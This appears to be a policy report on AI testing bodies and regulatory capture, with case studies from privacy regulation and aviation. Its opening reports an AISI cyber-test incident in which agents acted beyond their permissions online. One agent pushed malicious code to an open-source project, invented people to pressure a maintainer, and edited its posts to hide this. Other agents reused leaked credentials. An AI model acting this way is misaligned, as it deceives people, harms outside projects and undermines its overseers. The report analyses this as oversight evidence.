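The worst case involved an open-source project, whose code anyone can read and propose changes to. An agent tried to add malicious code and invented several people to persuade a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm.

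Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. Most of the 17 belonged to one long sequence by a single agent, so it is fairer to count runs than actions. Both of GPT-5.6 Sol's actions came from the same run, which leaves nine runs for Mythos 5:

- Mythos 5: 9 of 43 runs, or about 21 percent
- GPT-5.6 Sol: 1 of 35 runs, or about 3 percent

There is less independent evidence than even these figures suggest. One agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub, a code-sharing site, and later agents found and used them. GPT-5.6 Sol's run involved an access token that another developer's agent had left in public.

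AISI published its account within about a week. It told OpenAI about the incident on 3 August, and the company's reply, OpenAI (2026), appeared the next day with a link to AISI's findings. That left OpenAI little time to negotiate softer wording, though how much notice Anthropic had is undisclosed.

AISI also described its own mistakes. It had been too slow to reconsider open internet access as models became more capable, and had no monitoring designed for use while the tests ran. It had not told the agents what they were forbidden to do online. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe the task had no permitted solution. AISI planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models.

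This is the best evidence so far that a testing body without legal powers can publish results that developers would rather not see. But AISI could hardly have kept the incident secret, since a member of the public had opened the malicious code and GitHub had to help clean up what the agents left behind. OpenAI and Anthropic had also just disclosed incidents of their own. A harder test would be a damaging result that only AISI and the developer knew about, but outsiders would probably never find out if AISI suppressed such a result.

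About a month later, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from AISI. Ticong (2026) pointed out how soon this came after the incident in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. The White House's request, which OpenAI also received, is a better explanation than Anthropic punishing a tester for bad publicity, although the timing fits that explanation too.

The incident also affected testing in more ordinary ways. Ticong reported that Anthropic paused some outside cyber evaluations and tightened the controls on them. OpenAI promised to review how it handles testers' requests for internet access and weaker safeguards. Both steps are sensible after such an incident, but they could make future tests less realistic.

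### Why CAISI publishes more about Chinese models

CAISI has published evaluations of China's DeepSeek models, in September 2025 and May 2026, and of two models from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. It found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, but behind the leading American models.

CAISI's work on American models is much harder to follow. Since its predecessor's joint reports with AISI in 2024, the public has learned about most of its tests from the developers. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gives AISI's cyber results with scores and margins of error but covers CAISI's in a few sentences without figures.

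CAISI and AISI published a joint report on Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, on 23 July 2026, a week after the model's release. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of the 32-step network attack on average, while the most capable American models reached step 28.5 (CAISI, 2026). In a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, it never ran its own code on the target, but the best American models did so in about 20 of 41 tasks.

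The text gives the American results as group averages, without naming the models. It also criticises Kimi K3's safeguards for failing to stop the model from attempting attacks. The testers had turned off the American models' safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, so the report does not compare those safeguards with Kimi K3's.

CAISI has several innocent reasons to treat American and Chinese models differently. It can ask an American developer to fix a weakness privately, but warning users may be its most practical option when the developer is Chinese. Testing an unreleased American model also involves trade secrets. In addition, the Trump administration's 2025 AI plan told CAISI to study Chinese models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party views, and to publish the results "as appropriate". Under those instructions, CAISI might have published in the same pattern even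 if its testers had never had contact with OpenAI.

Confidentiality cannot be the whole explanation, because AISI tests many of the same American models under voluntary agreements and publishes their scores. Confidentiality also does not require CAISI to leave the American models unnamed after their release.

An American open-weight model would be a useful test because CAISI could study it without the developer's help. If CAISI reported on it as fully as it did on Kimi K3, that would support the innocent explanations.

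### How the White House took control of CAISI's work

CAISI's budget limits what it can do. It receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* estimates CAISI's 2026 funding at about $15 million, which includes half of a $10 million loan spread over two years. On that estimate, AISI has almost six times as much money. AISI also has more than three times as many staff.

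CAISI also lost two directors in 2026. The White House removed Collin Burns in April after four days. Transformer reported that this was partly because of the administration's hostility to his former employer, Anthropic. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months (Stanciuc, 2026, *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months*). In a letter the next month, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) described both men as ousted. The director of NIST, CAISI's parent agency, took over as acting head, and the job was still vacant in November.

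Control over its findings also moved elsewhere. The June executive order on voluntary previews directed the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for testing models' cyber abilities. Under the order, the NSA's director decides when to share those assessments with developers and researchers.

The following week, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports while the administration put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* relays their fears that people could use models such as Mythos for cyber attacks or biological weapons. Those fears are a reasonable argument for withholding some technical details, but a weaker one for withholding every report. Some officials also thought the order gave a new group work CAISI was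 already doing.

Members of both parties objected. On 26 June the Republican senator Ted Budd (2026) asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that its findings helped American researchers and that its reports on DeepSeek had helped businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models.

The pause was only partial, since the Kimi K3 report appeared in July. But Khanna complained in August that CAISI's latest evaluations of Chinese models no longer covered propaganda and censorship, which the administration's own plan had asked it to study. ABC News reported that by November CAISI had stopped publishing its research.

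The same Associated Press report cited two anonymous former officials who said the government had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the center. Critics feared that political appointees could now alter or mute the center's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring CAISI more attention and money, which could happen even if the critics are right.

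### Companies that withhold models and politicians who withhold reports

CAISI and AISI have had similar relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic. Both received deep access in 2025, and both employ people who came from developers. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, once led work on model alignment at OpenAI. Only CAISI went quiet in 2026, after the White House told it to, which suggests that closeness to companies is not enough on its own to silence a testing body.

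The comparison is rough, because the bodies differ in size and the British government has fewer domestic frontier developers to promote. But there is no public sign that a company asked for the pause. OpenAI had called for CAISI to be strengthened the week before the news broke, though companies may take a different position in private.

Industry influence could also reach a testing body through politicians. Transformer attributes the June decision to restrict Anthropic's models to a struggle among the president's advisers, in which several business leaders also had a say. CAISI seems to have tested the model days earlier, with little effect on the outcome. A company that wanted testers to say less publicly might get further by lobbying the White House than by befriending the testers. Rules about how often officials meet engineers would not prevent such lobbying.

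A legal right of access to models would protect a testing body from companies that withhold them. To be protected from ministers who withhold its reports, the body would also need its own budget and a legal duty to publish. The AI Security and Innovation Act, a bill before Congress in mid-2026, would write CAISI's role into law and raise its funding to $20 million. This would make CAISI harder to abolish, though Transformer's coverage of the bill does not mention a duty to publish.

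AISI faces the same risk because it is part of a government department and has no legal basis of its own. The government has not disclosed whether a minister has ever held back an AISI report.

### What is known about particular tests

The table covers the tests with the fullest public record.

| Test | Time allowed | Access given | Who published the results | Effect on release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
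| ChatGPT Agent, by CAISI, 2025 | Undisclosed | Early access, then attacks on the released product | OpenAI | None, as the product was already out |
| OpenAI's biological safeguards, by AISI, 2025 | May to August, across two launches | Helpful-only models, safeguard prototypes, monitors' reasoning | OpenAI | No delay disclosed; stronger safeguards |
| Safeguards on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, by both, 2025 | Undisclosed | Unprotected to fully protected models, live classifier scores | Anthropic | No delay disclosed; redesigned safeguards |
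| Claude Mythos Preview, by AISI, 2026 | Undisclosed | A version from before deployment; other terms undisclosed | AISI | Any influence on the decision to restrict it is undisclosed |
| GPT-5.5 cyber tests, by both, 2026 | Undisclosed | A near-final version and one that refused less | AISI for its own tests; OpenAI summarised both | No delay disclosed; updated safeguards |
| Cyber tests of seven models, by AISI, July 2026 | Started 25 July; AISI stopped them on 28 July | Open internet, cyber classifiers off | AISI | Not a release test |
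| Kimi K3, by both, 2026 | A week at most between release and report | Released model, with a limited set of tests | CAISI and AISI | None known |

Whoever publishes a report does not necessarily control its contents. For these tests, neither the testers nor the companies have disclosed whether a developer could ask AISI or CAISI to change or remove a finding, or whether the testers approved the companies' summaries of the testing.

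No launch is publicly known to have been delayed because of something AISI or CAISI found. Perhaps companies fixed the serious problems in time, or the testers found nothing serious enough to justify a delay, or companies launched despite the findings. The US government did delay GPT-5.6 in 2026, but Transformer reports that CAISI was only peripherally involved.

System cards provide some further evidence, but it is weak. The cards for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable credit AISI with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with finding none. CAISI may have found fewer because it has fewer people. It may also have reported some in secret, in which case the cards understate how many it found.

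### Why there is no comparison group

To find out whether closeness changes the results, a researcher would need to compare close and distant testers who had the same model, access and time. Nobody can do this now, because developers give unreleased models only to testers they have agreed to work with. Outsiders who test the released model may find less simply because they have less access. Comparing CAISI's tests of Chinese and American models does not solve the problem, because those tests differ in access and timing as well as closeness.

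Better disclosure could supply a comparison from tests that have already happened. AISI and CAISI could publish a register of every test they asked for, perhaps a year late so that companies had time to fix the weaknesses. For each test it would give:

- the dates of the request, the access and the launch
- the versions and documents the company provided
- the number of serious weaknesses, and how many the company fixed before release
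- any changes to the published findings that the company or a minister requested
- whether any of the testers had worked for the developer

The register would have to include requests that companies refused, or it would show only the relationships that worked. Researchers could then check whether testers report fewer serious weaknesses in a former employer's models, or whether findings disappear after a company reads the draft. There might be only a few dozen tests a year, and the companies with the closest ties to testers may also be the most careful, so the answers would be tentative.

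AISI could get a clearer answer by giving two of its teams the same model and the same access, but letting only one talk to the developer until both had written up their findings. With more than 100 technical staff, it could probably do this for an occasional model, as long as the developer allowed enough time before launch.

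## Evidence from privacy regulation

For about thirty years, privacy regulators have done work that resembles AI oversight. The technology changes faster than the law, the companies know more than the officials, and the regulators' offices are small for what they have to cover. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) leads on consumer privacy but also has to police unfair competition and other consumer deception. Diamantis and Nithyanand point out that it received more than 3.3 million complaints in 2021.

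### What privacy officers told Bamberger and Mulligan

For their book *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Berkeley professors Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan studied what companies do about privacy, as opposed to what the law tells them to do. They carried out more than 100 interviews in the United States, Germany, France, Spain and Britain, mainly with corporate privacy officers but also with engineers and regulators.

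The leading American and German companies had the strongest privacy practices, although the two countries' laws were very different. Their privacy officers were senior, had access to the board, and had staff inside the teams that designed products, so someone could object while a design was still easy to change. In France and Spain, privacy work mostly meant meeting formal requirements. Bamberger and Mulligan told the law professor Daniel Solove that British privacy officers came from lower levels of management.

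In *Privacy in Europe*, an earlier article on part of the same research, Bamberger and Mulligan (2013) trace much of the difference to how specific the rules were. The FTC enforces a broad ban on "unfair or deceptive" practices. German law is more detailed, but companies still had to interpret it, and German regulators mostly advised them. Companies in both countries therefore needed someone who could work out what privacy required of a new product. French companies had detailed registration rules to follow and left such questions to the regulator. Spain's regulator publicly fined companies for breaking formal rules, so companies there concentrated on following those rules.

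But an engaged regulator and an open-ended rule were not enough. Although German law had long required companies to appoint an independent data protection officer, the officers said they had become powerful only recently. Mulligan and Bamberger's *Why Are German and U.S. Practices so Similar* attributes this change to higher fines, bad publicity, and new laws requiring companies to disclose data breaches. Works councils, which represent employees inside German companies, used news of breaches to demand changes. In the United States, privacy campaigners did much the same, and the FTC backed its friendly workshops with the threat of enforcement.

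Scandal could also change a company without a change in the law. In 2004 Yahoo gave the Chinese government information that identified a dissident journalist, Shi Tao, who went to prison. Members of the US Congress later called the company's leaders moral "pygmies". Yahoo gave its privacy staff more money and authority, and some years later it fought the National Security Agency in a secret court over demands for customers' data.

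These interviews are better evidence of what good companies do than of what makes bad companies improve. For the American part of the research, reported in *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground*, Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed privacy officers whose peers had identified them as industry leaders. The officers were also describing their own jobs, and nobody measured whether customers' data was any safer. Bamberger and Mulligan called the lessons of their 2013 article tentative.

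Waldman (2020), in *Privacy Law's False Promise*, studied the same kind of open-ended rules and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. He also interviewed privacy professionals and engineers, as well as executives at firms selling compliance software. He found that when a rule is vague, a company's staff decide what it means and tend to read it as a duty to reduce the company's legal risk. They produce training sessions, checklists and audits, and judges and officials then accept these as proof that the company has obeyed the law.

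Both accounts could be right, because a vague rule leaves room for willing companies to do better and unwilling ones to do very little. The outcome probably depends on whether anyone outside the company checks. Waldman's list of unclear rules includes the FTC's settlements with individual companies, the best known of which is with Facebook.

### The FTC and Facebook

In November 2011 Facebook agreed to settle eight Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charges of deceiving its users. For instance, it had told them they could share information only with friends, but apps their friends used could still collect it. The FTC (2011) barred the company from making further false claims and required a privacy programme, which outside assessors would check every two years for 20 years. Once the order became final in August 2012, each violation could cost the company up to $16,000.

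Formally, this was cooperation backed by law, but the FTC dealt with Facebook's privacy programme largely through PricewaterhouseCoopers (PwC), an accounting firm whose client was Facebook. PwC reported three times that Facebook's privacy controls were "operating with sufficient effectiveness to provide reasonable assurance". MLex's *FTC-mandated privacy assessments fall short of expectations* (2019) explains why these reports meant little. Facebook chose the standard the assessors applied and could change it between assessments. The assessors needed only a "reasonable basis" for their conclusions, and a written policy was often enough. They might confirm that new employees had taken privacy training without checking whether anyone followed it.

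Facebook let makers of phones and other devices retrieve data from users' profiles once they had passed a certification process. In the first assessment, in 2013, PwC warned that it saw little evidence that Facebook checked what the manufacturers told it. Facebook responded by replacing the control with one that only required manufacturers to agree to its data policy, and PwC found no exceptions in the next two assessments.

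The FTC had received the 2013 warning, and its staff asked some questions. In a letter that became public three years later, Facebook (2018) answered a June 2015 question about how the assessment had treated companies Facebook had bought. That question was about the assessment's scope, and asking it did not require staff to inspect the controls.

An app developer, Aleksandr Kogan, used a personality quiz to collect data about the people who took it and their friends. He passed the data to Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm. Facebook found out in December 2015 and asked the firm to delete the data, but did not tell the users. PwC's assessment for February 2015 to February 2017 still found no problems. According to CBS News' *Audit Cleared Facebook Despite Cambridge Analytica Leaks*, it is unclear whether Facebook had told PwC about the transfer.

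The press broke the story in March 2018, and Facebook eventually said up to 87 million people were affected. The press reports, not anything in an assessment, led the FTC to investigate. Something similar had happened with Google, which had signed a similar settlement in 2011. The Wall Street Journal reported that Google was bypassing privacy settings in Apple's Safari browser, and the FTC sued, although PwC had given Google a favourable report too.

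In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, almost 20 times the largest previous privacy penalty anywhere and equal to about 33 days of its 2018 revenue. The FTC (2019) alleged that Facebook began violating the 2012 order within four months by removing a notice telling users that their friends' apps could receive their information, and that it kept sharing this information until at least June 2018. If so, the violation lasted more than five years and continued through three favourable assessments. According to Privacy International's *Facebook reaches consent decree with the Federal Trade Commission*, Mark Zuckerberg had told Congress that Kogan and Cambridge Analytica deceived Facebook and that the company had not broken the order.

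Two of the five commissioners voted against the settlement. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, Chopra (2019) argued that the violations came directly from Facebook's business of selling advertising based on users' behaviour. The settlement did not change that business, and it gave executives what he called blanket immunity. The majority replied that the agency's career staff had investigated for more than a year and recommended these terms.

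Under the new order, which took effect in 2020, assessors could no longer rely mainly on what managers told them and had to gather and test evidence themselves. The order also barred Facebook from misleading the assessors and let the FTC approve or remove them. The next assessor, the consulting firm Protiviti, found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy programme. The FTC (2023) then proposed tougher terms. According to *FTC Attempts End Run to Ban Meta from “Monetizing” Minors’ Data*, a commentary by the law firm Kelley Drye, Protiviti's first report was evidently the source of many of the FTC's allegations.

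This is almost a before-and-after comparison. The company and the subject were the same, and the report was more critical under stricter rules for the assessor. But the assessor had also changed, and any firm following PwC after Cambridge Analytica had a reputation to protect. The scandal also led to the stricter rules, so even the part of the system that worked without press coverage resulted from the scandal.

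Acting on the problems took longer than finding them. The 2023 proposal would have barred Meta (formerly Facebook) from launching new or modified products until the assessor confirmed in writing that its privacy programme complied. Meta went to court, and an appeals court revived its challenge in May 2025. In April 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether the FTC could reopen the case (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt*, 2026).

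David Vladeck, who was a senior FTC official when Facebook and Google signed their first settlements, told MLex, "Now that we know what we know, we probably would write them differently."

### Britain's clearance of Google Street View

Facebook's assessors trusted the company's paperwork. In Britain the regulator itself went to look at the evidence, and still missed what mattered.

Google's Street View cars photographed streets for its online maps. In the spring of 2010, questions from Hamburg's data protection authority led to the discovery that the cars had also recorded fragments of what people sent over unsecured Wi-Fi networks. Google told Britain's privacy regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), that this was a mistake. ICO staff examined a sample of the data at Google's London offices. According to the law firm Hunton, the ICO announced on 29 July that the sample contained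 no "meaningful personal details" that could identify anyone.

In October Canada's privacy commissioner, whose technical staff had examined the data, reported that Google had collected whole emails, usernames and passwords. The ICO reopened its enquiries, explaining that it had been waiting for its foreign counterparts' findings (quoted in SCL's *ICO Reverses into Google Street View*, 2010). In November it found a "significant breach" of the Data Protection Act. Google had to sign an undertaking to improve and accept an audit. The ICO had recently gained the power to impose fines of up to £500,000 but did not use it.

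Robert Halfon, a Conservative MP who had been criticising the Information Commissioner's Office in Parliament, discovered that it had sent lawyers but no technical staff to Google in July. Christopher Graham, the commissioner, answered that "most of the job that we do isn't about technology", according to Silicon UK's *Information Commissioner Rejects MP’s Criticism*. He was probably right about the job as a whole, but finding out whether a mass of recorded fragments contains passwords takes someone with the technical knowledge to search for them.

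The office had defended itself more broadly on 1 November, saying that it wanted to "remain evidence-based" and avoid being drawn into emotive arguments, and that no other regulator investigating Street View had yet taken direct enforcement action. It was also advertising for a technology adviser and planning a panel of industry experts, which were sensible steps but came after the clearance.

The ICO reopened the case in 2012, after a report by the US Federal Communications Commission showed that a Google engineer had designed the software to collect this data and had told colleagues, including a senior manager. The IAPP (2012), an association of privacy professionals, reported that the ICO now thought it likely that Google had acted deliberately. Weeks later, Google admitted that it still held some British data it was supposed to have deleted in December 2010. The ICO ended the case with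 an enforcement notice, again without a fine.

By then the press had noticed that Google's privacy manager in Britain, Stephen McCartney, had worked at the ICO during the first investigation. BBC's *Google hired former UK data privacy official* reports that Halfon spoke of a "cosy relationship". The ICO replied that McCartney had played no part in the investigation and that it had only politely acknowledged his later emails from Google. No public evidence contradicts this, and the early clearance can be explained without favouritism. The officials lacked technical skill, accepted Google's account of its own intentions, and saw only a sample that, according to SCL's *ICO and Google Street View*, Google had given them access to.

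Public anger kept Parliament discussing the case, but the facts came from regulators in Germany, Canada and the United States, who investigated more thoroughly and each corrected the earlier account.

### Ireland's regulator and its European counterparts

Google, Meta, Apple, TikTok and several other technology companies have their European headquarters in Ireland. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU privacy law that took effect in May 2018, this makes Ireland's Data Protection Commission the lead privacy regulator for most of what they do across the EU. The commission grew from about 30 staff in 2014 to more than 200 by the end of 2023.

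The early dealings between Ireland's data protection office and Facebook are a fair example of what rapport can do. In 2011 an Austrian law student, Max Schrems, and his supporters sent the office 22 complaints about the company. The office could not impose fines, but it audited Facebook in Ireland, published recommendations in December 2011, and reviewed the company's progress the following year. Facebook agreed to switch off facial recognition for European users, which was more than the audit had asked for. The audit also covered apps, but existing apps could keep collecting data about users' friends until 2015.

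Schrems complained again in June 2013, this time about Facebook's transfers of data to the United States. The Irish commissioner at the time declined to investigate because the European Commission had already approved the arrangement under which companies sent the data. Schrems went to court, and in 2015 the EU's Court of Justice struck the arrangement down. The Irish office fined Meta over its transfers in May 2023, almost ten years after the complaint.

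Under the GDPR, critics mainly accused the office of delay. The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, calculated in 2021 that 98 percent of the major cross-border cases referred to Ireland were still unresolved. The office disputed this, and by its own figures it had concluded most of the cross-border complaints it was leading. The counts differ partly because the office included the many complaints it had settled by agreement, which never led to the formal, binding decisions that campaigners were counting.

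Other European regulators can object to Ireland's draft decisions. If the regulators cannot agree, the European Data Protection Board, on which they all sit, decides by vote. Readers can use the board's decisions to compare what Ireland first proposed with what companies ended up owing.

| Case | Fine Ireland proposed | Final fine |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter, late report of a data breach, 2020 | €135,000 to €275,000 | €450,000 |
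| WhatsApp, unclear information for users, 2021 | €30 million to €50 million | €225 million |
| Facebook, use of data for advertising, 2023 | €28 million to €36 million | €210 million |
| Meta, transfers to the United States, 2023 | None | €1.2 billion |

In the WhatsApp and Facebook cases, each final fine was at least four and a half times the highest amount Ireland had proposed. In the advertising case, the board also rejected Ireland's view that Facebook could treat personalised advertising as part of its contract with users, which would have removed the need for their consent.

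The office said in its defence that it had to act fairly and produce decisions that would survive in court. Helen Dixon, commissioner from 2014 to 2024, argued that the law was new, the cases were complex, and critics mistook care for reluctance. In the transfers case, the office thought an order to stop the transfers was enough and a fine would be disproportionate. It also pointed out that its fines made up about two-thirds of the total across Europe in 2022. But the other regulators had pushed some of those fines up, and Ireland would be expected to have the highest total because the largest companies are there.

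The office took one of its disagreements with the board to court and lost. In January 2025 the EU's General Court ruled that the board had been entitled to order a further investigation of Meta.

Closeness to the companies is one possible reason for the low proposals. Another is that Ireland's economy depends heavily on these companies for jobs and tax, which could influence officials even without lobbying. A third is ordinary legal caution in an office facing some of the best-funded litigants in the world. The fines alone are not enough to distinguish between these reasons or to meet Carpenter and Moss's standard for proving regulatory capture. However, regulators who were further from the companies consistently wanted higher fines when looking at the same files.

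Ireland's later decisions have needed less correction. Its regulator fined LinkedIn €310 million in October 2024 and TikTok €530 million in May 2025, and no other regulator objected to either draft decision. The Irish regulator may have become stricter, or it may have learned what the board would accept. Companies have appealed against most of the big fines, so Ireland has collected only a small part of the money.

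In September 2025 the Irish government named Niamh Sweeney as one of the Data Protection Commission's three commissioners. Sweeney had lobbied for Facebook in Ireland and later for WhatsApp in Europe. Campaigners complained to the European Commission that the appointment undermined the regulator's independence. The Irish authorities replied that she had won an open competition run by the state's recruitment service. A commissioner who knows how Meta prepares for an investigation could be useful, and Sweeney shares decisions with two colleagues. The appointment would be easier to judge if the regulator published which cases she recuses herself from.

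### The law the FTC asked for in 2000

In the late 1990s the FTC first tried trusting the industry to regulate itself. It had flexible power over unfair and deceptive practices, which Solow-Niederman's *The Overton Window and Privacy Enforcement* describes, but no general privacy law to enforce. Companies were setting up privacy seals, badges that a website could display if it met a private organisation's standards.

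In 1998 the agency checked on progress by surveying about 1,400 websites. It found that only 14 percent of the commercial ones told visitors anything about how they used personal information. It recommended a law to protect children's privacy, which Congress passed that year, but gave the industry more time on everything else. In 1999 it reported that a broader law was still not appropriate.

In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission changed its position and voted three to two to ask Congress for a privacy law. Most websites now said something about privacy, but only 20 percent of a random sample at least partly met all four of the agency's basic standards: telling people what the site collects, giving them a choice, letting them see their data, and keeping it secure. Among the busiest sites the figure was 42 percent. Only 8 percent of the random sample had a privacy seal.

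Congress did not pass the privacy law the FTC had requested. Timothy Muris, who became the agency's chairman in 2001, preferred to enforce existing law more vigorously. After the attacks of 11 September, Congress was more interested in giving the government access to data than in restricting companies. Twenty-five years after the FTC's request, the United States still had no general consumer privacy law, and the agency was policing Facebook through a negotiated settlement.

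The episode partly supports the case for building trust first. Officials set a measurable test, gave the industry about two years to meet it, and asked for a law when the results disappointed them. But an agency cannot make legislators act on what it has learned, and by 2000 the companies were larger and better organised than when the experiment began. It is hard to say how much the wait mattered, since Congress might have refused in 1998 too.

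### How Edward Snowden affected the GDPR

In January 2012 the European Commission proposed the GDPR to replace Europe's existing privacy laws. American companies and the US government lobbied hard against parts of it, and members of the European Parliament submitted almost 4,000 amendments. In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, leaked documents showing that the agency was obtaining data from large American technology companies.

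Agustín Rossi, a political scientist, argued in a 2018 article that without the leaks, business lobbying would have weakened the regulation. Before the leaks, the negotiations were an example of what Culpepper calls quiet politics. Afterwards, politicians who sided with American technology companies had to explain themselves. Nikhil Kalyanpur and Abraham Newman argued in 2019 that foreign companies can normally strengthen a business coalition by joining it, but that the American companies became a liability to their European allies once the public was paying attention.

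One clause shows the effect. An early draft had barred companies from handing Europeans' data to foreign courts and authorities without approval. After American lobbying, the Commission dropped the clause before publishing its proposal. In October 2013, four months after the first leaks, the Parliament's civil liberties committee put a version of it back. The committee also raised the maximum fine from the Commission's 2 percent of a company's worldwide turnover to 5 percent. The final law has a weaker version of the clause and a maximum fine of 4 percent.

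However, officials had drafted the GDPR before the Snowden leaks, much as American officials already had a drug bill ready in 1937. Many member states continued to resist the GDPR after the leaks, and the EU adopted it only in April 2016. Part of the Parliament would have pressed for high fines anyway, and we can't know how the negotiations would have gone without the leaks.

Public anger at the government spying Snowden exposed helped pass the GDPR, which had already been drafted. But the GDPR mainly regulates companies and public bodies in their ordinary work and does not cover national security, so it left much of that spying unaddressed.

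### Which lessons carry over to AI testing

The clearest lesson for AI concerns the checks that companies arrange for themselves. The White House accord of September 2026 relies on internal controls, audits and board oversight, as Facebook's first settlement, in 2011, relied on a privacy programme and a hired assessor. It is worth asking of both who chooses the standard, whether the company can change it after a bad result, whether the auditor may rely on a manager's word, and whether the government can remove the auditor. In the 2011 settlement the answers favoured Facebook, and the assessors found almost nothing.

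Government testing of AI models is less exposed to this weakness. The AI Security Institute runs the model and attacks its safeguards, so its findings depend little on the company's policy documents. It also has the technical staff that the ICO lacked in 2010. But it still depends on what the company chooses to show it, as the ICO did with Google's sample.

Review by more than one regulator also seems to matter more than the debate about rapport suggests. Other countries' regulators exposed the Street View data and raised Ireland's fines. This is a reason for more than one government to test the same AI model and compare results without the developer present. The White House's request that British testers wait their turn worked against this. The EU has given enforcement against frontier developers to the European Commission, which avoids the Irish bottleneck but means that no board of other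 regulators can overrule a lenient decision.

Bamberger and Mulligan's findings apply only partly to AI. Frontier developers already employ senior safety staff, so an open-ended duty might work for them as it did for the leading American and German companies. But breach laws also exposed those companies' failures, and works councils or campaigners made use of the information. Compulsory reporting of AI incidents could have the same effect if the reports became public, but in the EU they go mostly to officials.

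Of the lessons from privacy regulation, the speed of enforcement after a scandal applies least to AI, because it depends on regulators already having legal powers. The FTC was able to fine Facebook about 16 months after the Cambridge Analytica story broke because it already had a binding order to enforce. After a comparable AI scandal in Britain, Parliament would first have to pass a law. The European Commission is in a better position because the EU has already passed one.

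Privacy penalties could also be useful even when they came late. Facebook paid for conduct that had begun almost seven years earlier, and the penalty could still discourage the next violation. If an AI model helped somebody release a dangerous virus, a record fine seven years later would be of little use. Regulators would need to stop such a model before its release, and the privacy cases offer almost no guidance on how to do that. The FTC proposed a control of this kind in 2023, which would have barred Meta from releasing new products without an assessor's approval, but three years later it had still not taken effect.

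## Evidence from aviation, medicines, nursing homes and pollution audits

Unlike most privacy regulators, the officials who approve aircraft and medicines can keep a product off the market until they are satisfied with it. But they depend on the manufacturer for information, and often for staff or money. Nursing homes and textile factories have less in common with AI, but researchers have measured whether trust or independence changed how people behaved there.

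### How Boeing's staff came to check Boeing's aircraft

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, must certify a new airliner design before airlines can fly it. The FAA authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to do part of this work on its behalf while they remain on the manufacturer's payroll. Most countries' aviation regulators delegate in a similar way because it gives them access to experts they could not easily hire.

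The FAA certified Boeing's 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the planes crashed, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. Both had software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. On each flight, a faulty sensor repeatedly activated MCAS, and the pilots could not regain control.

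The FAA invited NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to help examine how it had approved the plane's flight controls. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes an agency with far too few people for the job. Boeing had about 1,500 people in its authorised organisation. The FAA office overseeing them had 45, including 24 engineers, and only two technical staff covered each Boeing aircraft programme. The FAA at first let Boeing's organisation accept about 40 percent of the certification plans. It delegated more as the project went on, including the safety documents on MCAS, which it had originally kept for itself.

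Boeing also changed MCAS during the project. It first designed the system for high-speed manoeuvres and then extended it to low speeds, but did not update some of the documents it gave the FAA. The description of MCAS was scattered across several of these documents. Some FAA staff knew the system existed, but could not have learned from the documents which signals it relied on or how far it could move the tail. References to MCAS disappeared from the draft pilots' manual, so the FAA board that decides what training pilots need was not fully aware of it.

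The reviewers believed that the FAA would probably have obtained a safer design if it had been more involved. This is an expert judgement, made after two crashes had shown where the problems were. The reviewers thought that even extensive delegation could be safe with adequate oversight.

More FAA engineers might not have caught everything, because Boeing and the FAA shared some assumptions. Boeing assumed that pilots would respond correctly within about four seconds if MCAS went wrong. In that time, MCAS would move the stabiliser, the adjustable surface on the tail, only a little over one degree, at 0.27 degrees a second. The four seconds came from FAA guidance for test pilots, who know that a fault is coming. The reviewers found no study to support that figure, and they cited research in which airline pilots took much longer.

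### Whether the 737 MAX was a case of capture

The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) was harsher, blaming "grossly insufficient oversight by the FAA" and attributing it to regulatory capture. Staff of the Democratic majority wrote the report after an 18-month investigation that collected about 600,000 pages of records and included two dozen official interviews.

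The FAA's failure is consistent with capture, but the agency could have failed in the same way because it had too few experienced engineers and they saw only fragments of the design. The two explanations may also be connected, since an agency that delegates most of its work has less reason to hire its own engineers. Carpenter and Moss's standard for showing capture also requires evidence that Boeing sought weaker oversight and did enough to bring it about, which the number of staff on each side doesn't provide.

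According to the international review, Boeing and the FAA worked closely as organisations, but Boeing's procedures kept its authorised engineers at some distance from their FAA counterparts. An engineer with a concern had to try to resolve it inside Boeing first. Engineers could contact the FAA directly on narrow technical questions, but then had to give Boeing a summary of the conversation. The reviewers found signs of undue pressure on these engineers, as the FAA's own office had after interviewing them. Boeing's procedures thus made it hard for its engineers to give the informal warnings that advocates of rapport count on.

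### What Congress changed and what Boeing has regained

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Airliner manufacturers can still use their own employees for certification, but the FAA must now approve those employees and assign advisers to them. The act forbids managers to interfere with these employees' work. It also requires manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information and stops the FAA from delegating decisions on certain critical features until the agency has checked the assumptions about how pilots will react.

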